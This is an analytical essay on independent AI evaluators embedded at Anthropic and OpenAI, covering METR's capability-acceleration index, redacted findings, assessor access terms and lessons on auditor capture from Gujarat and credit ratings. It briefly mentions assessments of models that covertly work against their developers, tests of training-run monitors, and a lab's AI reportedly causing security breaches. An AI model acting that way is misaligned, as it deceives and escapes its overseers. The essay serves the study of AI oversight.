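The main published evidence is a number called AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI built the original index because a single benchmark soon stops being useful for comparing models, as their scores get close to 100 per cent.

It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, then predicts the model's score:

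predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α*ᵦ*(*Cₘ* − *Dᵦ*)))

A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent on it, one with 160 should score 73 per cent, and one with 170 should score 88 per cent. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, the models with capabilities of 160 and 170 should score 27 and 50 per cent. The second benchmark still separates strong models after the first has become too easy, and models tested on both connect the two scales.

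To measure acceleration, METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. For Anthropic's models, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point means the same at every level of the scale. The formula defines all points as equal, but a 10-point gain may require a different amount of research, or have a different practical effect, at the top than at the bottom.

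Outsiders can't recalculate the 1.9 estimate because it depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models raised it from about 1.7. He adds that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. METR's access therefore added something that public data could not have supplied. It also made the result more dependent on Anthropic, which supplied the scores and owns the index.

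### Why the figure falls to 1.4

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The two explanations have opposite implications. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and really gained 14 in the last year, but the recorded scores of the older models are 5 points too low. The newest model would appear to be 19 points ahead of them, and a true ratio of 1.4 would look like 1.9. This could happen without anyone intending to mislead, because Anthropic's SWE-bench setup changed from one model to the next, and an older model tested in a weaker harness would score below its real ability.

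Other developers might instead have trained their models with popular benchmarks in mind. Their scores could then have risen by 13.5 points a year before October 2025 while their real ability rose by 10. This would make the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was and the later acceleration look smaller, so the 1.9 figure would be closer to the truth.

An evaluator could test which explanation is better by running old and new models from several labs on fresh, unpublished questions in the same harness. The acceleration would shrink if Anthropic's older models did better than their recorded scores predict, and grow if rivals' older models did worse. Labs would have to cooperate, because they withdraw old models from public use. Until someone does this, the benchmark evidence supports an acceleration of roughly 1.4 to 1.9, and METR's figure of two depends partly on evidence that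 readers can't see.

The difference has large consequences for conclusions that other people draw from the report. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute supplied a share *c* of the earlier progress and still grows at its old rate, the pace of improvement in methods must rise by a factor *s* for overall progress to double:

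2 = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*, so *s* = (2 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With *c* between a third and a half, *s* is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. Cotra assumes that research depends about equally on labour and compute for experiments, so labour has to rise by the square of *s*, or about 6 to 9 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then suggests about 10 because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

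If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same formula gives an *s* of 1.6 to 1.8, and labour needs to rise by 2.6 to 3.2 times. A modest disagreement over the lab's index therefore leads to a large disagreement over how much of its research AI already does.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

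The missing material bears on several of the main findings. Cotra writes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are missing. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check the argument for either conclusion.

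METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. It made these disclosures at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. It also cautioned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

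This right matters because selective redaction can mislead even when every published sentence is true. If an evaluator has six pieces of evidence that a lab is speeding up and four that it isn't, and the lab removes five of the six, a reader will see one for and four against, and may conclude the opposite of what the evaluator did. Publishing the overall conclusion prevents that. But the reader then has to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing all the evidence, which works only as long as the evaluator has a good reputation and nothing to gain.

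In this case the redactions probably made the public argument for acceleration weaker than the private one. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that AECI is just the part of the case it was allowed to make. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he wants Congress to demand the full version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects more strongly that the public got the conclusion without the evidence.

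Anthropic's reason is plausible. Evidence about how a lab has sped up its research would also show competitors how to do the same, which would increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. But this only justifies hiding the evidence from competitors. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions, without revealing anything to competitors. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving a second auditor this kind of access.

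### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic had added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private numbers to calculate what one of the company's early indicators meant for the pace of research, and got a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

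The public sentence was defensible as a summary of the central estimate but misleading about the uncertainty, since no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Two is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its US filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it had already done so.

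METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had little basis for questioning the company's wording.

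METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before, in a review published in May of the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

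METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. When Anthropic prepared changes to its report, METR published a second review but kept the first available and told readers to start there. This precaution is useful because a lab could otherwise make criticism look mistaken by correcting its report in response.

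These reviews are some evidence that METR doesn't simply defer to Anthropic, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a serious dispute, because METR accepted the company's overall conclusion both times. An evaluator would face much more pressure if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

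OpenAI can redact confidential information from the evaluators' reports and ask them to delay publication. The other terms vary:

| Assessment | Subject and length | Tools and access | What the lab can keep out | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | AI's effect on the pace of research; 11 weeks | Internal data, interviews and free tokens; restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models | Any non-public information | Main conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
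| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; tools and compute for independent tests | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors may follow | METR sets priorities and designs experiments within the chosen run | Confidential information | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
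| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; 6 weeks | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts; some of Transluce's own tools | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Results on released models, and which access requests OpenAI declined |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire's own analysis platform | Confidential information | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

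Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its six weeks of access begin in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the compute and supplies the devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

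It is reasonable for a lab to screen visitors for security when they will see unreleased models. But the lab could also use screening to turn away a person known for harsh reviews, and outsiders would have no way to tell. It could reduce suspicion of this by giving the evaluator written reasons for each refusal and letting the evaluator publish the number of people refused.

The rule on internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish any results about it. Evaluators moved inside labs largely because the worst problems may occur before release, so the rule keeps out of the public report some of the evidence that only an embedded assessor could collect. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes to the committee if OpenAI's staff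 and executives don't resolve them. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the organisation under review.

METR's terms at OpenAI give it more control over the analysis. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can decide what to look for, sample versions of the model from different points in training, and search the records for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The largest run was a sensible choice because it probably matters most and choosing it leaves OpenAI less room to pick a flattering example, but the finding will apply only to that run.

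Goodfire's work differs in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms this is supplementation, which gives the lab extra expertise but is only a limited check on it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that the company values its independence. Readers of its findings should still know about OpenAI's interest, since a future sale to OpenAI would make Goodfire part of the lab.

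Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he objects that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI says the pilots fulfill a separate commitment under an agreement with the White House, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't final.

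Anthropic has also changed its terms. In an October 2026 update on independent evaluators, it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It said it couldn't veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. The assessment METR published three weeks later shows why "narrow" needs a definition, since a redaction that covers only trade secrets can still remove most of the important evidence.

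### What employees can tell an assessor

Interviews can reveal things that no log contains, such as whether managers pressed a team to skip a test. Apollo may talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

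Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If the system's logs have a two-week gap, Apollo can publish the finding. If the engineer instead says that colleagues were afraid to report problems, there may be no record of it, and Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing claim about itself. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something relevant.

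There is a fair argument for a rule of this kind, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal answer from the company is more reliable than an employee's casual remark. But a right of reply would also deal with that problem. The evaluator could publish the claim without naming the employee, say how many people made it, and print the company's answer beside it.

The rule is more worrying because of a dispute the month before. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being faulted for communicating with METR in the wrong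 way, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the terms of the November assessments unacceptable.

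A lab could reassure its staff by stating in writing which subjects they may discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish them for doing so in good faith. The assessor could choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager present. The assessor should also report how many people declined, because ten reassuring interviews are weaker evidence if another thirty employees refused to talk.

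### Reporting the conditions

Apollo Research regards the right to explain the limits on its work as an essential part of its agreement, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". METR and Transluce negotiated similar rights. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether an evaluator had looked for a problem and found nothing or whether the lab had prevented it from looking.

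Separate agreements still make reports hard to compare. One evaluator may describe its redactions in detail but leave out who approved its staff, while another does the opposite. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which they should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare reports point by point and notice omissions.

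A standard like AEF-1 makes restrictions visible but doesn't remove them, so Transluce can follow it and still be unable to publish a result about an internal-only model. The disclosed restrictions should affect how much readers conclude from an audit. They hardly weaken a finding that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a released model. But if Transluce reports no serious problem, readers will need to know which models, tests and records it asked for and didn't get.

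Evaluators can also record what they need before they arrive. An assessor might list 20 items that would be enough to test the lab's claim, then report that the lab provided 15 and refused 3, and that 2 didn't exist. Transluce's promise to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers comes close to this. Writing the list in advance would help further, because an evaluator who has spent weeks with a lab's records may start to think that whatever the lab provided is enough.

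The length of a visit also limits what an audit can find. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. A lab knows when a short visit will start and could postpone a risky experiment until it ends. If the records are complete, Apollo's access to past training records makes such evasion harder, because a lab can't easily change what happened months earlier. An assessor could check for missing records by comparing them with the lab's use of computing power.

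## Who pays and picks the auditor: evidence on capture

An assessor with complete records and the right to publish may still hold back a finding that would hurt the lab. Such capture doesn't require bribery or even conscious dishonesty, and it can happen by several routes:

- Fees: the company pays the auditor and could pay someone else instead.
- Repeat business: the auditor wants the company to hire it again, or wants other companies to hear that it is lenient.
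- Side services: the auditor also sells the company consulting or software, and could lose that income too.
- Social and career ties: the auditor's staff have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to work there.
- Future access: the company shows the auditor things that few outsiders see, and can stop doing so.
- Dependence on tools: the auditor can't do the work without the company's software, data or computers.

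The best evidence on capture comes from other industries, and most of it concerns money.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

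The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

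The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
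- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants outside the reform to find out how often auditors lied under the old system. The auditors there didn't know anyone might check their work. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors and measured at the same points in each plant, so differences in equipment can't explain the results.

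The clearest example is dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the backchecks found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

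Across all pollutants, the reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed system. Better auditors joining the reform therefore can't explain the improvement. The same people became much more honest when their incentives changed, which also counts against a pessimistic view, traced by Duflo and colleagues to the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial.

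About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reform than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the highest readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate audits changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

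The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the result, because every plant in the reform got all four and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor more business.

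When performance pay began, a year after the other changes, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reform rose by 0.26 standard deviations. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants outside the reform after a backcheck there. Checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy therefore probably helped. Nobody knows how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

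### Credit ratings and the other side's money

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, but a few agencies, such as Egan-Jones, charge investors instead. This lets researchers compare the ratings that the two kinds of agency give the same company.

Some evidence suggests that fees from borrowers inflate ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which found that the gap between ratings from a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid one was wider where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* quotes research with a similar conclusion about its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P), though Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in advertising it. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of CDOs,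 bundles of debts sold to investors. They found that the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

Another study compared different types of debt with the same rating from Moody's. An A rating should mean about the same risk whoever the borrower is. But Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) gives these downgrade rates for A-rated debt after five years:

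| Type of debt | Share downgraded |
|---|---|
| CDOs | 53% |
| Corporate bonds | 27% |
| US city and state bonds | 6% |
| National government bonds | 3% |

InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* covers a study by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund, and its headline attributes favorable ratings to fees. Moody's rejected the study's methods and said the results relied too heavily on the financial crisis. That objection is strongest for CDOs, many of which collapsed with the US housing market. The gap between companies and governments is harder to dismiss, but these borrowers differ in many ways besides what they pay, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of fees.

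Qin and Zhou's newer study, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025), found no general advantage for either way of paying. It compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that borrowers pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and either similar or worse in accuracy. Borrowers pay both S&P and Fitch, so something other than who pays must explain the difference between them.

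Investors who pay for ratings have their own interests. Some must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond that pays high interest also has a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid high interest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also punished Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know which investments its clients held.

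That case prompted an experiment, *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) explains that graduate business students acted as rating analysts. All of them saw the output of a general rating model. Some also learned that an important client would profit if the rated company did well, and others that the client would profit if it did badly. The students' ratings favored the client's interests, but less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to examine the rating closely. Students aren't professional analysts, but the result fits what Fazeli found in real ratings.

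Competition from an agency paid by investors, rather than by the companies it rates, may help. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014) summarises a study in which S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same market. Another study, *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found evidence that borrower-paid agencies improved when tighter regulation threatened their market power. Neither Egan-Jones's entry nor the regulatory threat was random, so other events could have contributed to the improvements. But both studies suggest that an auditor does better work when someone else might show it to be wrong, even if the audited company still pays.

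### Enron and the rules that followed

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

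In 2002, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted which other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

The 2002 rules limited companies' ability to influence auditors through consulting fees, as in Andersen's case, and added outside checks on auditors' work. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. The effect of the 2002 rules on honesty is much harder to measure than that of the Gujarat reform, because the 2002 rules applied to all public companies at once and left no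 randomly assigned comparison group.

### What AI evaluators take from labs

The main AI evaluators have different funding policies. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows payment from AI developers but requires Transluce to disclose it. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

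AVERI, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works on audit standards but doesn't conduct audits. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts API credits but no cash from frontier developers. Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists AVERI's other backers.

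| Organisation | Cash from AI companies | Free access, tokens or computing | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Accepts free tokens and access | Some staff have close social ties to lab employees |
| Transluce | None in 2025, but its policy allows it | May accept computing credits; OpenAI covers computing for its 2026 pilot | Lab employees gave 38% of its 2025 revenue |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market-rate fees | OpenAI provides tools and computing for its 2026 pilot | Has a product team for monitoring AI agents |
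| AVERI | None from frontier developers | Accepts API credits | Donations from current and former lab employees and from an AI insurance company |

METR's policy does the most to prevent fees from influencing its findings. Apollo's offers partial protection by refusing any payment that depends on what it finds. But the main pressure on the Gujarat auditors was that plants could choose someone else the next year, and a fixed fee doesn't remove that pressure. Repeat business is a real consideration for Apollo, whose 2026 pilot at OpenAI follows several earlier projects with the company. Apollo defends fees as a way to build an industry that can pay for good work until better arrangements exist. This is reasonable, since donations may not grow as fast as the demand for audits.

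Free tokens are harder to judge. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't financially independent because the tokens it accepts are worth millions of dollars. When METR uses tokens to test a lab's model, they cover a cost of the test, and paying for them would just send donors' money to the lab. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, so if a lab withdrew them, METR would lose something of value beyond the audit. METR describes the tokens as "significant" but gives no figure in its account of its funding. An annual figure would help readers judge how much METR depends on each lab.

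Donations from lab employees raise a similar problem. In 2025, Transluce received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, but if they own shares in their employers, a damaging report could reduce their wealth and their future donations. However, they may want tougher scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage says AVERI's donors do. Transluce publishes exact figures, so readers can take the risk into account, while METR avoids the risk by banning such donations.

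Funding policies cannot remove social ties between auditors and labs. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also traces links through donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. According to Gyges, $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that RAND and Coefficient Giving always intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

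These links give METR's staff reasons to sympathise with Anthropic. They don't show that METR changed a finding, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once. Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check, but the comparison with financial auditing is useful. Gyges suggests that an outside firm review METR's conflicts of interest, which would be more convincing than METR's own assurance.

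An auditor who may later apply for a job at a lab also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that METR competes directly with frontier labs for staff, because assessing the labs' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work there.

### Products, takeovers and investors

Some evaluators also sell products or plan to, which could recreate Andersen's problem. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (2026), Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a separate product team to work first on software for monitoring AI agents. If a lab bought the software, Apollo could lose both audit fees and software sales by publishing a harsh audit of that lab. Apollo's published norms bar grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, but they don't mention product sales.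 The separate team and new governance rules may reduce the pressure, but the company as a whole would still lose the money.

Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and its policy lets developers pay for products. Each year, it must disclose the share of its revenue that comes from developers. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI also has contracts with AI companies including Google, according to its *Support us*, although most of its money comes from grants and donations.

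Goodfire has ties to two competing labs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to the company several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but its shareholders still have a reason to want good relations with a possible buyer. Anthropic's stake could push the other way, since Anthropic might benefit from a harsh report on a rival. These pressures may not cancel out, and an evaluator with investors in the industry should name those investors in its reports.

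### The pressure to keep access

METR's account of its early-2026 risk assessment at four companies gives the most direct evidence of pressure on an AI evaluator. METR said that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected the design of the assessment and smaller decisions during it. Each company could withdraw without METR telling the public. METR also had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

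METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. A careful auditor might do the same without any pressure, but readers can't tell whether METR required equally strong evidence for flattering claims. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. The episode shows that the need for access influenced METR's decisions, but not that its conclusions were wrong.

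If companies can quietly drop out of an assessment, the overall picture could be distorted even if every published finding is accurate. In Gujarat, roughly 30 per cent of plants failed to submit an audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for it, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. An AI company risks much less by dropping out of a voluntary assessment. An evaluator could prevent this distortion by publishing the list of participants at the start.

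There is little direct evidence of capture in AI auditing beyond METR's account. Nobody has compared paid and unpaid evaluators on the same model or secretly rechecked a sample of their results. In Gujarat, the regulator, auditors and plants already considered the audits unreliable, but only the backchecks showed how often the reports were false. Without similar checks in AI, the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that capture is rare.

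### Which remedies the evidence supports

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million per company, enough for several audits at the AAL-2 level, which start at around $1 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

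The fund would remove the direct link between an evaluator's income and the lab it is auditing. It resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that the plants there didn't provide the money and had to accept the auditor. If AI companies could stop contributing when they disliked the results, they could put pressure on the fund instead of the evaluator. Fixed contributions for several years, with no role for companies in choosing assessors, would address this. The fund also couldn't make a lab give its evaluator access, which only a binding agreement or a law would secure.

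Random assignment would stop labs from choosing lenient evaluators, but AI has few evaluators to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified for the same standard task. OpenAI's four assessors have different skills, so drawing lots between Goodfire and METR for a study of a model's inner workings would make little sense. A fund could instead draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each task, and it should probably assign them for more than a year because learning how a lab works takes time. Duflo and colleagues make the same suggestion for financial audits, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books.

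Koivula and Tlaie also recommend that evaluators rotate between companies after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the UK must. But false reports were common in Gujarat even though the state limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant. When a firm's time at one plant ended, another plant could hire it for its leniency. Rotation may weaken friendships between auditors and company staff, but it does little to reduce the influence of fees while companies choose their own auditors. In AI, it would also waste scarce knowledge of each lab by moving evaluators who have built it up.

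A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a lab. OpenAI included cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures in its protocols for the 2026 pilots. The Gujarat experiment didn't test cooling-off periods, so the case for them rests mainly on common sense. A long ban on joining a lab could make it even harder for evaluators to recruit. Stopping people from assessing a company they recently worked for or still own shares in would be less of a burden. Apollo already excludes staff with a financial interest from the relevant evaluation.

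Backchecks have the best support and don't require a new funding system. A second evaluator, with no stake in the first one's reputation, would rerun a random 20 per cent of the first evaluator's tests. If the first evaluator had falsified *n* results and a rerun always exposed a false result, the chance of catching at least one would be about 1 − 0.8*ⁿ*. That is 67 per cent for five false results and 89 per cent for ten. Random errors would also produce some disagreements, so the second evaluator should look for differences that consistently favour the lab.

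A second team can check test scores by measuring them again, but this works less well for judgments such as whether a risk is low. For those, the second team could read the same unredacted evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first team's. For either check, the lab would need to keep the tested model version and records available after the first evaluator has left.

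## How other fields treat test tools the auditor does not control

A second evaluator who reruns a test with the same faulty tool will probably get the same wrong result. Financial auditors, vehicle regulators and criminal courts have long had to decide how far to trust records and software that belong to someone else.

### Financial audit: checking the client's own figures

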